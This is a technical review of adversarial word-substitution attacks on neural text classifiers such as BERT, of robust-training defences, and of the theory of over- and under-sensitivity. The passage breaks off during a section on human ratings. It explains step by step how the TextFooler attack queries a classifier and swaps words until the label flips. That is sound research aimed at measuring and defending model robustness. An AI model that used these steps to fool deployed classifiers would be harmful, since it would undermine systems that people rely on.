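# What adversarial robustness in text classifiers reveals about learned representations

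## Word-substitution attacks, robust training and the competing explanations

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review. Neural classifiers do this with high accuracy on ordinary test data, but many change their prediction when someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms. In adversarial word substitution, an attacker picks replacements that change the prediction but should not change the correct label.

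A classifier is robust if its predictions withstand such replacements. Several training methods raise robustness a great deal, but it is less clear how they change the classifier internally. They may give it a better grasp of the words that decide the label, make it less responsive to changes of every kind, or do little more than teach it the attacker's synonyms. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models no larger than BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, whose base version has 110 million parameters.

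### From words to a label

A classifier first looks up a word vector, a list of numbers (often 300), for each word in the text. Earlier training on large amounts of text has set these numbers so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. The network then combines the word vectors into a single vector for the whole text, called the text's representation. The term "representation" also covers the activations a model computes for a single word or at an earlier layer. A final layer turns the text's representation into a score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

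Architectures differ mostly in how they combine words. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, built three classifiers for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. Their bag-of-words model averages the word vectors, so word order has no effect on its output. Their convolutional network (CNN) applies filters to short runs of neighbouring words, and their LSTM, a recurrent network, processes the words in sequence. Both then average the results. BERT splits words into pieces and passes them through 12 layers, each of which updates every piece's vector using the others. Its classifier uses the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text.

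Replacing a word changes the input vector, which shifts every value the network computes from it. Ordinary training does not specifically prevent this shift from changing the prediction when the new word is a synonym.

### How a substitution attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that later studies use as a standard test of robustness. The testing program sends texts to the classifier and sees only the label and the confidence that come back. Take an invented review, "The film is slow but the acting is wonderful", and suppose that a classifier labels it positive with 90% confidence. (All numbers in this example are made up.)

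1. The program ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in "positive" falls. Without "film" the confidence is 88%, and without "acting" it is 84%. Without "wonderful" it drops to 40% and the label flips, in which case the program adds the rise in confidence for "negative" to the score. "Wonderful" therefore comes first and "acting" second. Function words such as "the" drop out of the ranking.
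2. It lists candidate synonyms for the top word: up to 50 nearest neighbours whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original (1 means that two vectors point the same way). For this step the program uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which their makers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Say the list holds "marvellous", "wondrous" and "wonderfully".
3. It filters the list. "Wonderfully" goes, because it is an adverb. The program puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, and a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores how close the new sentence is to the old one. Candidates below a set threshold go too.
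4. It swaps. If a surviving candidate flips the label, the program takes the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word. Here "wondrous" brings the confidence to 61% and stays in. Then "performing" replaces "acting", the confidence falls to 46%, and the classifier labels "The film is slow but the performing is wondrous" as negative.

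Most readers would still call that review positive, if oddly worded, though researchers dispute how often such swaps really keep the meaning.

On IMDB, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing an average of 6.1% of the words in each review. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds an edit that makes the classifier wrong, was about 85%. A CNN's accuracy fell from 89.2% to zero. The attack queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per review.

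Those queries suggest that successful edits are unusual. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define a classifier as robust on a text if it correctly labels every text that the allowed substitutions can produce, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it isn't robust. Attacking BERT, they found a counterexample for more than 89.7% of the IMDB reviews they tried, replacing 4.5 words on average. They then drew substitutions at random, and in more than 90.66% of the neighbourhoods they examined, the probability that BERT kept the correct label was above 0.9. Most reviews therefore have adversarial rewordings, but these are usually a small share of the possible ones, which is why a classifier can handle everyday variation in wording well and still fail almost every worst-case test.

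### Training on substituted texts

The obvious remedy is to add reworded texts to the training data, which is called substitution-based training. The substitutions can be random or chosen by an attack.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) trains classifiers on randomly reworded text. Each word has a pool of up to 100 related words, and every training step replaces the words of each text with random draws from their pools. At test time, the method rewords the input many times in the same way and takes the most frequent label. An attacker who swaps words for synonyms changes the pools used for the draws, but the pools of synonyms overlap, so the swaps can change each label's share of the reworded versions by at most a limited amount $q$. Ye and colleagues compute $q$ from the overlaps. When the winning label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$, they certify that no allowed synonym swap can change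 the prediction. On IMDB, they certified 81.16% of reviews for a CNN and 87.35% for BERT.

Very large pools made the CNN less accurate on unaltered reviews. With 20 words per pool, it classified 88.47% of them correctly, and Ye and colleagues could certify 65.58%. With 1,000 words per pool, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54%. The likely reason comes from Jia and colleagues, who found that when they grouped words by linking neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER fills its pools by following similar chains, nearest words first, with a somewhat different threshold for closeness. A very large pool therefore probably includes words of the opposite sentiment, and training on it rewards the classifier for ignoring the difference.

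In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), A2T ("Attacking to Training") uses an attack to choose the word substitutions. Before each pass through the data, it attacks a sample of the training texts, with the current classifier as the target, and then trains the classifier on the original and attacked texts with equal weight. TextFooler would be slow for this, so A2T ranks words by gradient (how steeply the classifier's error changes with each word's vector), which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network instead of a separate pass for each word. It also uses a smaller network to compare sentences. In a timing comparison, generating the attacks took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

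A2T training reduced the success rate of its own attack against BERT on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. Results were more mixed for attacks not used in training. TextFooler's success rate dropped from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but barely changed on a set of short film reviews (91.6% to 90.6%) and rose slightly on Yelp reviews (55.9% to 57.9%). The success rate of PSO, an attack that takes its replacements from a different lexical resource, fell from 43.8% to 16.5% on IMDB, so the gain sometimes extends beyond A2T's own synonym list.

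In the same paper, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 93.96% of the stored TextFooler texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT on IMDB. But when TextFooler ran a new search against the A2T-trained model, it still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. Testing on stored adversarial texts can therefore badly overstate a model's robustness.

### Training on shifted vectors and on ranges

Embedding-based adversarial training skips words altogether and shifts their vectors. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, trace its use on text to work by Miyato and colleagues from 2017 and set out its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

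$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(v(x)+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $v(x)$ is the word vectors of text $x$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the weights of the classifier $f$, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The inner part searches for the shift $r$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low under that shift. The shifted vectors usually fall between those of real words, so they don't correspond to any text a person could type.

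That looseness makes the method less robust to actual word swaps. Dong and colleagues tested it on IMDB with the genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. Accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to 20.1% for an LSTM and from 7.0% to 36.7% for a CNN. Their variant, ASCC, restricts each shift to a weighted mixture of the vectors for a word's listed synonyms and nudges the mixture towards a single real word. With ASCC, accuracy under attack reached 79.0% for the LSTM and 78.2% for the CNN.

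They also used the word vectors from an ASCC-trained model to initialize an LSTM, which they then trained in the ordinary way. That LSTM kept 73.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9% for an undefended model. In this case, much of the robustness seems to be in the word vectors themselves, before the network combines any words.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a form of certified training, which aims at a guarantee. Jia and colleagues adapted it from image recognition. For each position in the text, they take the vectors of the original word and all its allowed substitutes and record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. If "wonderful" has 0.2 in some coordinate, "wondrous" 0.3 and "marvellous" 0.5, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5. These intervals then pass through the network in place of single numbers. A layer that multiplies this coordinate by −2 yields an interval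 from −1.0 to −0.4, and a layer that sums over words adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately. This continues through to the final score, which is also an interval. If that whole interval lies on the correct side, no combination of the allowed substitutions can flip the label.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the intervals allow. Jia and colleagues widen the intervals gradually during training. The bound is pessimistic because the intervals also cover combinations of coordinates that belong to no word, so a review without a certificate may still be safe.

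They compared IBP with normal training and with data augmentation, which in their case meant adding four randomly reworded copies of each training text. The results for the CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews were these:

| Training method | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, since a stronger attack might find more errors and a tighter bound might certify more reviews. The columns differ by less than one point for IBP.

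Augmentation falls short on IMDB largely because a median review has $10^{31}$ allowed rewordings, and four random copies cover almost none of them. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one short sentence follows from another, the attacker has far fewer words to change, and augmentation came close to IBP (70.8% against 73.7% for a model with attention).

IBP training made the model more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained CNN scored only 86% on its own training data, less than the normally trained model scored on unseen reviews, and making the network larger did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the range of substitutions acts like heavy noise. Their failure analysis is consistent with IBP training producing less confident predictions. When the genetic attack succeeded against the IBP-trained CNN, the model had been more than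 70% confident in the correct label in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normal model.

SAFER, A2T, ASCC and IBP all start from a source of candidate synonyms and target real word swaps. Unrestricted vector shifts serve mainly as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely and often improves ordinary accuracy a little, but they can also help against word swaps. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list results for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler. Plain BERT scores 10.3%, while FreeLB, which uses vector shifts, scores 29.0% and its successor FreeLB++ scores 45.3%. Both also score about a point higher than plain BERT on unaltered reviews.

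### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud's own method takes the regularising idea much further. Each entry in a growth bound matrix is an upper limit on how fast one output coordinate can change as one input coordinate changes. Training adds the sum of these limits to the loss, so that the network learns to change its output only slightly when the input moves in any direction, including directions that don't lead to a synonym. For an LSTM on IMDB, the sum fell from 96.50 to 45.33.

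The reported robustness is high. Their CNN kept between 76.3% and 84.3% accuracy under three attacks on IMDB and had 90.2% on unaltered reviews, compared with about 76% under attack and 81.7% on unaltered reviews for IBP. With BERT, they report 90.6% under TextFooler. The next best entry in their table, at 84.4%, is Text-CRS, a 2024 method that, like SAFER, certifies robustness by averaging over random variants.

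SAFER scores only 9.5% in that table, slightly worse than undefended BERT, although Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. The two numbers are compatible because a certificate covers only the substitutions in a stated list, and TextFooler accepts more distant neighbours than SAFER's list does. The evaluations may also differ in other ways, such as how the averaging step was run.

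The word "certified" also needs care in recent papers. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, the same figure as their accuracy under the PSO attack. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because another attack might fool the model more often, whereas a certificate should give a lower bound. Their theorem bounds how far the output can move, but the 84.3% does not come from applying that bound to each review. IBP's certified accuracy, by contrast, is computed from bounds on each review.

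The newest defence in this line, from June 2026, is the smooth growth bound tensor. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a penalty on curvature, or how quickly the network's sensitivity changes from one input to the next. They derive it for LSTMs and CNNs only. Under attack, their LSTM keeps 85.6% to 92.4% accuracy on IMDB, and their CNN keeps up to 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic classification task. They again describe the 90.7% figure as certified, and it again matches the PSO column.

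The gains Bouri and colleagues report over earlier methods look much smaller on inspection, because they compute accuracy under attack only over texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. On Yahoo! Answers, their CNN classifies 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, down from 72.6% with normal training, so its reported 90.7% accuracy under attack amounts to about 57% of all texts. The older growth bound matrix method scored 67.3% in the same column, apparently counted over all texts. If so, the curvature penalty made the CNN worse overall on this task.

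BERT is the largest classifier in either paper, so state-of-the-art work in 2025 and 2026 still uses models of the size researchers used in 2019. The main results in both papers are accuracy on unaltered texts and accuracy under synonym attacks. A method that makes a network less sensitive to input changes in any direction should do well on the second measure almost by design, and neither measure tests edits that ought to change the label.

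### Three explanations

A classifier is over-sensitive if it changes its prediction after a meaning-preserving edit, which leaves the correct label as it was. It is under-sensitive if it keeps its prediction after a meaning-changing edit, a small change that alters the correct label, such as replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful". Substitution attacks test only for over-sensitivity.

According to the better-understanding explanation, robust training makes predictions depend more on what determines the correct label. Jia and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they treat adversarial examples as exposing gaps in a model's understanding, though they call robustness to substitutions only a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that understand language. A2T mildly supports it, having raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 93.97% to 94.49% and improved accuracy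 on texts from a different source in six of eight comparisons. However, these small gains could equally come from regularisation.

According to the reduced-sensitivity explanation, robust training makes predictions respond less to changes of every kind, including those that matter. The growth bound penalty is designed to do this, and IBP and S-GBT lose accuracy on unaltered texts, as one would expect if training removed some useful sensitivity along with the harmful kind.

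According to the learned-substitutions explanation, the model learns the attacker's word swaps and little else. Dong and colleagues' transplanted word vectors fit this explanation, as does A2T's weak performance against TextFooler on short reviews. The large drop in PSO's success rate on IMDB fits it less well.

Each explanation could be correct for a different training method, and more than one could apply to a single model. Their predictions differ, and the following table gives them relative to a normally trained model of the same kind.

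| Test | Better understanding | Reduced sensitivity | Learned substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Prediction stays the same more often | Prediction stays the same more often | Prediction stays the same more often, for swaps that training covered |
| Antonym swaps | Prediction changes at least as often, as it should | Prediction wrongly stays the same more often | Little difference, unless the training swaps included antonyms |
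| Unseen attacks | Robustness carries over, including to other kinds of rewording | Robustness carries over to most small edits | Robustness carries over only where the new attack uses similar swaps |
| Shuffled word order | Prediction reacts more where order decides the label | Prediction reacts less | Little difference |
| Probes for grammar and meaning | More information is readable from the representation | Less information is readable, if the loss of sensitivity reaches the representation | Little difference, apart from synonyms lying closer together |

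Nearly every defence paper reports results on synonym swaps, but these results barely distinguish the competing explanations. Antonym swaps distinguish them best, because better understanding and reduced sensitivity predict opposite results there.

Shuffling words is informative only on tasks where order matters. A review full of praise is still recognisably positive in any word order, so a sentiment classifier may be right to give the same prediction after the shuffle. Probes test what information can be read from a model's internal activations, but the final layer may never use that information. A model could therefore respond less to every edit and still pass a probe for grammatical information.

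## What the robustness objective rewards in theory

Most of the training methods described so far try to lower the same quantity, the robust error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for images as

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

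An input $x$ counts as an error if at least one change $\Delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ makes the classifier $f$ output something other than the correct label $y$. For word substitution, a set of allowed rewordings replaces this size limit.

The formula uses the same label $y$ for the original text and every altered version, which is valid only if no allowed change alters the correct label. If a change does alter it, the formula counts the right answer as an error. To score perfectly on a text, a classifier has to assign $y$ to the original and to every altered version in the neighbourhood.

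Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that gives every input the same label is constant in every neighbourhood. On IMDB, which has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, this classifier would get half of them wrong, so accuracy on the original texts rules it out. But that accuracy depends only on the originals. A classifier can keep the same label in a wide region around each one, change it somewhere in the empty space between them, and still score well on both accuracy and robustness.

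The same paper gives a geometric example of this fault in a classifier that is right on almost all test data. Points with 500 coordinates lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on by measuring its distance from the centre, but it ignores 10 of the coordinates. An attacker can enlarge the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner", which is under-sensitivity. An attacker can also start with a point on the outer sphere and enlarge the ignored coordinates while shrinking the others, keeping the point on that sphere, until the classifier wrongly switches to "inner", which is over-sensitivity. Ignoring the 10 coordinates causes both failures, but a test for over-sensitivity finds only those that start on the outer sphere.

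### When distance and label disagree

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with a different one. Otherwise it is misaligned, and no single $\varepsilon$ works for every input.

An invented example has three one-word reviews with two-dimensional word vectors: "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (0.6, 0) and "bad" at (0, 0.4). "Bad" is closer to "good" (0.4) than "great" is (0.6). With a radius below 0.4, the ball around "good" contains neither of the other words, so a classifier can be robust at "good" and still get "great" wrong (over-sensitivity). Increasing the radius enough to cover "great" also covers "bad", so a classifier that is robust in the larger ball must call "bad" positive (under-sensitivity).

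Real word vectors can have this problem. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) notes that "good" and "bad" often end up close together because word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear. The counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses reduce the problem because counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart.

If the training data included the one-word reviews "good" and "bad", the error would show up in training, because no classifier could be both correct and robust on the two. As Tramèr and colleagues observe, an overly robust classifier can fit its training data only if no two examples with different labels lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Long film reviews almost always meet this condition, because two reviews rarely differ by only one word. A classifier can then fit the training set while wrongly keeping its prediction the same when a changed word reverses the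 correct label.

It is less obvious why such a classifier should also do well on new test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a small model, given here without its weaker features. One feature, $x_1$, is either +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the correct label. Another, $x_2$, is +1 or −1. In general $x_2$ has little to do with the label, but in a cleaned-up dataset, with unusual cases removed, it matches the label with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$ for some small $\alpha$. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 cannot flip the sign of $x_2$, so a classifier that uses only $x_2$ keeps its accuracy of at least $1-\alpha/2$ under attack. The accuracy of a classifier that uses $x_1$ falls to zero, because a change of slightly more than 1/2 flips its answer. The new answer is correct, since the change also flips the correct label, but the objective counts it as an error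 and so gives a better score to the classifier that uses $x_2$.

IMDB is a cleaned-up dataset in this sense, because it consists of strongly positive and strongly negative reviews. A classifier may be able to label a review by its overall amount of praise, without distinguishing "good" from "fair". The model does not determine whether robust training pushes text classifiers towards such cues, which is an empirical question.

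### Chains of synonyms

A hand-checked list of synonyms avoids the example above, since its compiler can leave "bad" off the list for "good". But a chain of reasonable synonyms can still connect words that express opposite judgments. Suppose the list links "good" with "fair", "fair" with "mediocre", and "mediocre" with "poor", and the classifier is robust at each of the four sentences made by putting these words into "The acting is ___". Robustness at "good" means that "good" and "fair" get the same label, robustness at "fair" extends this label to "mediocre", and robustness at "mediocre" extends it to "poor". All four sentences therefore get the same label, although the first praises the acting and the last condemns it.

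This conclusion holds only if the classifier is robust at the words in the middle, but training enforces robustness only at texts in the data. If the data contain only the "good" and "poor" sentences, the classifier can satisfy the objective at both by changing its label between "fair" and "mediocre". In a shorter chain, where "fair" is a neighbor of both "good" and "poor", the classifier cannot label "good" and "poor" differently and still satisfy the objective at both, because "fair" would need both labels. Denser data leave the classifier fewer places along the chain to put a boundary.

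Real chains can be very long. Jia and colleagues found a group of linked words that included both "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that was robust on every possible text under those links could not tell the two words apart. But accuracy under attack is measured on only a few thousand test reviews, so a classifier can score well and still separate the ends of the chain.

### Three definitions of robustness

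La Malfa and Kwiatkowska separate three properties that papers on text tend to run together.

| Definition | Texts or vectors covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every vector within $\varepsilon$ of the original text's vectors | Prediction stays the same |
| Discrete | Only those vectors within $\varepsilon$ that belong to real words | Prediction stays the same |
| Semantic | Texts that a stated linguistic rule produces from the original | Average performance is at most $\tau$ below performance on the task |

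Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because every real-word replacement within $\varepsilon$ is also one of the vectors within $\varepsilon$. The converse does not hold. In the invented example, a ball of radius 0.35 around "good" contains no other word, so a classifier that gives the wrong label at (0.3, 0), inside that ball, is robust in the discrete sense but not in the continuous one. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska regard this as a defect of the continuous definition, since wrong labels on vectors that match no word can stop a verifier from certifying a larger region in which every real word is safe.

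Semantic robustness works differently. It starts from a rule, such as "negate the verdict", which turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". An idealised judge, which the authors call an oracle, supplies the correct label for each new text. The classifier is semantically robust to the rule if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[p']\;\ge\;p-\tau$$

where $p$ is its performance on the task, $p'$ its performance on the new texts $S'$, and $\tau$ the tolerated loss. Under the negation rule the right answer changes, so a classifier that keeps its prediction fails. Synonym replacement is one possible rule, which makes discrete robustness a special case. Continuous robustness is not, since no rule for editing text can produce a vector that belongs to no word.

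The semantic definition is the only one of the three that takes into account the correct label of the edited text, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to write the rule and label the results, and a good score applies only to that rule (those tested were negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm). The definition also uses an average, while the other two cover the worst case.

### Merging synonyms by construction

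A defence can also satisfy the discrete definition without teaching the network anything. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a lookup table to replace every word in a cluster of synonyms with one shared code before the text reaches the classifier. If "good" and "great" share a code, the network receives the same input for both, so swapping them cannot change its prediction.

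The procedure goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. A word's neighbours are the 10 nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors. A word without a code takes the code of its closest neighbour that has one, or becomes a new code if none of its neighbours has one. It then passes its code on to any neighbours still without one.

The order in which words are processed can determine whether a chain of synonyms merges into one cluster. Suppose "good" comes first and gives its code to "fair". If "poor" comes next, it starts a new code and passes it to "mediocre", which leaves two sensible clusters. If "mediocre" comes before "poor", it takes the code for "good" from "fair" and passes it to "poor", so all four words merge. "Poor" is more common than "mediocre" in ordinary English, so frequency order would probably keep the clusters apart, but the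 procedure does not check what the words mean.

On IMDB, this lookup table reduced BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 89.5%. Under each of three synonym attacks, BERT's accuracy was 89.3% with the table and between 24.5% and 40.7% without it. The table raised a CNN's accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.1% to 71.8%. Wang and colleagues trained the network behind the table normally, so the gain need not involve a better grasp of meaning.

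Merging words may lose real distinctions, but Wang and colleagues conclude that this does not matter much. When they replaced 10% of the words in AG's News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, with arbitrary dictionary words, an ordinary CNN lost only 2.4% in accuracy. But this test measures how redundant the articles are, because an article about football is still recognisable as sport with a tenth of its words replaced. None of the replacements was chosen to change the correct label.

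In another experiment, they raised the distance limit from 0 to 1.2. Accuracy under attack peaked at a limit of 0.5 and then fell, which they attributed to clusters taking in words that are not synonyms. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only slightly over the whole range, so it is evidently a poor way to detect lost distinctions between words.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) shows the trade-off most clearly, in a defence against typing errors. An encoding is stable if a sentence and its misspellings map to the same code, and it has fidelity if different sentences keep different codes. An encoding that gives every sentence the same code is perfectly stable but useless. For full stability, any two words that share a possible misspelling must share a code. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so they merge. Shared misspellings form chains just as synonyms do, so "at"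 also merges with "about", although these two have no misspelling in common.

Their remedy gives up some stability to keep frequent words apart. With BERT, their best system averaged 71.3% accuracy across six tasks against every combination of allowed typos, while a typo-corrector reached 35.3% against a simple attack. Their measure of fidelity uses word frequency and no labels, so merging two synonyms lowers fidelity as much as merging two equally common antonyms. The measure would need other information to treat merging "good" with "bad" differently from merging "good" with "great".

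A similar example for images is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Small changes in brightness then have almost no effect, but Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) show that rounding can make a picture people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

The most direct experiments on under-sensitivity come from image classification, where researchers often call it excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its final values to an image. Only some of those final values serve as class scores. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures resembled the second image but kept the first image's scores exactly,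 for all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, a standard image network. The experiments put no limit on the size of the changes, so they provide little evidence about small edits, but they show that ordinary training already produces a good deal of under-sensitivity.

The paper attributes the effect partly to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once a few features predict the label. To test this, the researchers added a single pixel to each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the pixel's position indicating the digit. A ResNet's error rate was 0% with the pixel and 73.8% without it. The reversible network's error rate without the pixel was 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% when its training also penalised label information in the values that the classifier ignores.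 When background textures indicated the digit instead, that penalty reduced the error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%.

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether robust training makes classifiers more likely to miss small changes that turn one digit into another. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program applied small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments to training images of other digits, picked the closest match, and altered the original towards it within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of those who labelled it agreed on the same new digit.

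When the number of changed pixels was limited, 55 of the 100 images looked like a different digit to people, with about 26 pixels changed on average. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 21 images looked like a different digit, and 37 did when the limit was 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, and 88% of those succeeded at the 0.4 limit.

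The next table shows how often classifiers agreed with the new human label on the program's successful images. The last column gives the range across models defended against the relevant type of change.

| Allowed change | Undefended network | Defended networks |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of pixels | 80% | 38% to 58% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% to 14% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% to 18% |

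The size of the gap is uncertain. The middle row is based on only about 21 images. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the images with a limited number of changed pixels and on none of the images in the middle row. The three defended models in the first row scored the same in 2019 as in 2020, so one of them would have scored slightly higher than the earlier baseline.

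Models that differ only in how they were trained provide better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design against worst-case pixel changes, raising the limit on the size of those changes from one network to the next. The higher the limit, the less the networks agreed with people on the label-changing images. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended networks were.

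A certificate gives no protection here, because for many of these images a mathematically sound proof guarantees the wrong label. One network had a proof that at least 87% of test images keep their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 of the program's images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people on 12%.

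### What carries over to text

The core of the argument applies fully to text classifiers. If the allowed substitutions include an edit that changes a text's correct label, any classifier that is robust on that text misclassifies the edited version. This holds for every architecture and training method, including interval bound propagation (IBP).

These percentages do not carry over to text. A change of 0.4 in every pixel is large enough for a person to redraw most digits as different ones, whereas synonym lists allow much smaller changes, and the label of a long review rarely depends on a single word. Substitutions probably change the label more often in short texts and in tasks like SNLI, where one noun can decide whether a sentence follows from another. Human judges would have to determine how often the substitutions used in practice do so.

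In the MNIST experiments, robustness mostly stopped at the limit used in training. A network trained on changes of up to 0.3 scored 92% against attacks of that size but 7% against attacks of 0.4. Under-sensitivity extended beyond the training limit, with networks trained at a limit of 0.2 doing worse than undefended ones on label-changing edits of 0.3 and above. If text classifiers behave the same way, training them on synonyms could make them less responsive to antonyms, even if every synonym in the training data were correct.

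The theory is also limited to the final prediction, and Tramèr and colleagues state that it implies nothing about a network's feature layers. They cite work suggesting that the features of robust image models do separate classes, since it was hard to find two images with different correct labels but similar values in the layer just before the prediction. A text classifier could likewise give "good" and "poor" the same label while its representation separates them.

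### Whether better neighbourhoods solve the problem

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, so replacing these crude neighbourhoods with a better measure of similarity is not an easy way to remove the conflict. Given such a distance, a classifier needs only one example of each class and can assign every new input the label of the nearest one. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

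The proof still leaves room for better defences, because a defence needs only neighbourhoods that never cross a label boundary, not a distance that is right for every pair of texts. For sentiment, a cautious list that swaps "film" for "movie" and little else comes close to meeting that need. More cautious lists therefore reduce the under-sensitivity that the objective demands, but they cover fewer rewordings. Even longer lists miss many paraphrases, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that robustness to word swaps around "the movie was good" does not show that a model handles "an enjoyable thriller" correctly.

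No single synonym list suits every task either. Jones and colleagues give a numerical example in which 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by 3. Similarly, "thriller" and "comedy" are interchangeable when the label is the reviewer's verdict, but indicate different labels when the task is to identify the genre.

Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted digits slightly during training, changes they knew to be harmless. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the label-changing images, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network. Training on harmless edits only teaches a classifier what to ignore, so rewarding it for responding to meaning-changing edits requires training data that includes such edits with their new labels, for example reviews that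 people have rewritten as lightly as possible to reverse the verdict.

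## Whether adversarial substitutions preserve meaning

Adversarial training gives each altered text the label of the original. When a substitution changes the correct label, this training teaches the classifier to ignore the words that changed it. Several studies have used human raters to estimate how often substitutions change the correct label.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists a TextFooler attack on a review that calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. The new sentence leans towards praise, so BERT is arguably right, and training it on the old label would teach it to treat the two phrases alike. In another review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase is now nonsense,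 but the review's opinion of the film hasn't changed, so the old label still holds. Whether a substitution preserves meaning and whether it preserves the label are therefore separate questions, with quite different answers.

### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give the harshest assessment in *BERT is Robust!* They trained BERT on AG's News and on short Yelp reviews, then ran four attacks on 1,000 test texts from each. TextFooler takes its substitutes from neighbouring counter-fitted word vectors. PWWS takes them from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense, and applies no further filter. BERT-Attack and BAE both use the top 48 or 50 suggestions for each position from a masked language model, a network trained to predict hidden words. BERT-Attack requires a cosine similarity of only 0.2 between the old and new sentences, while BAE requires 0.936.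 On Yelp, BAE succeeded on 31.5% of reviews and each of the other attacks on more than 90%.

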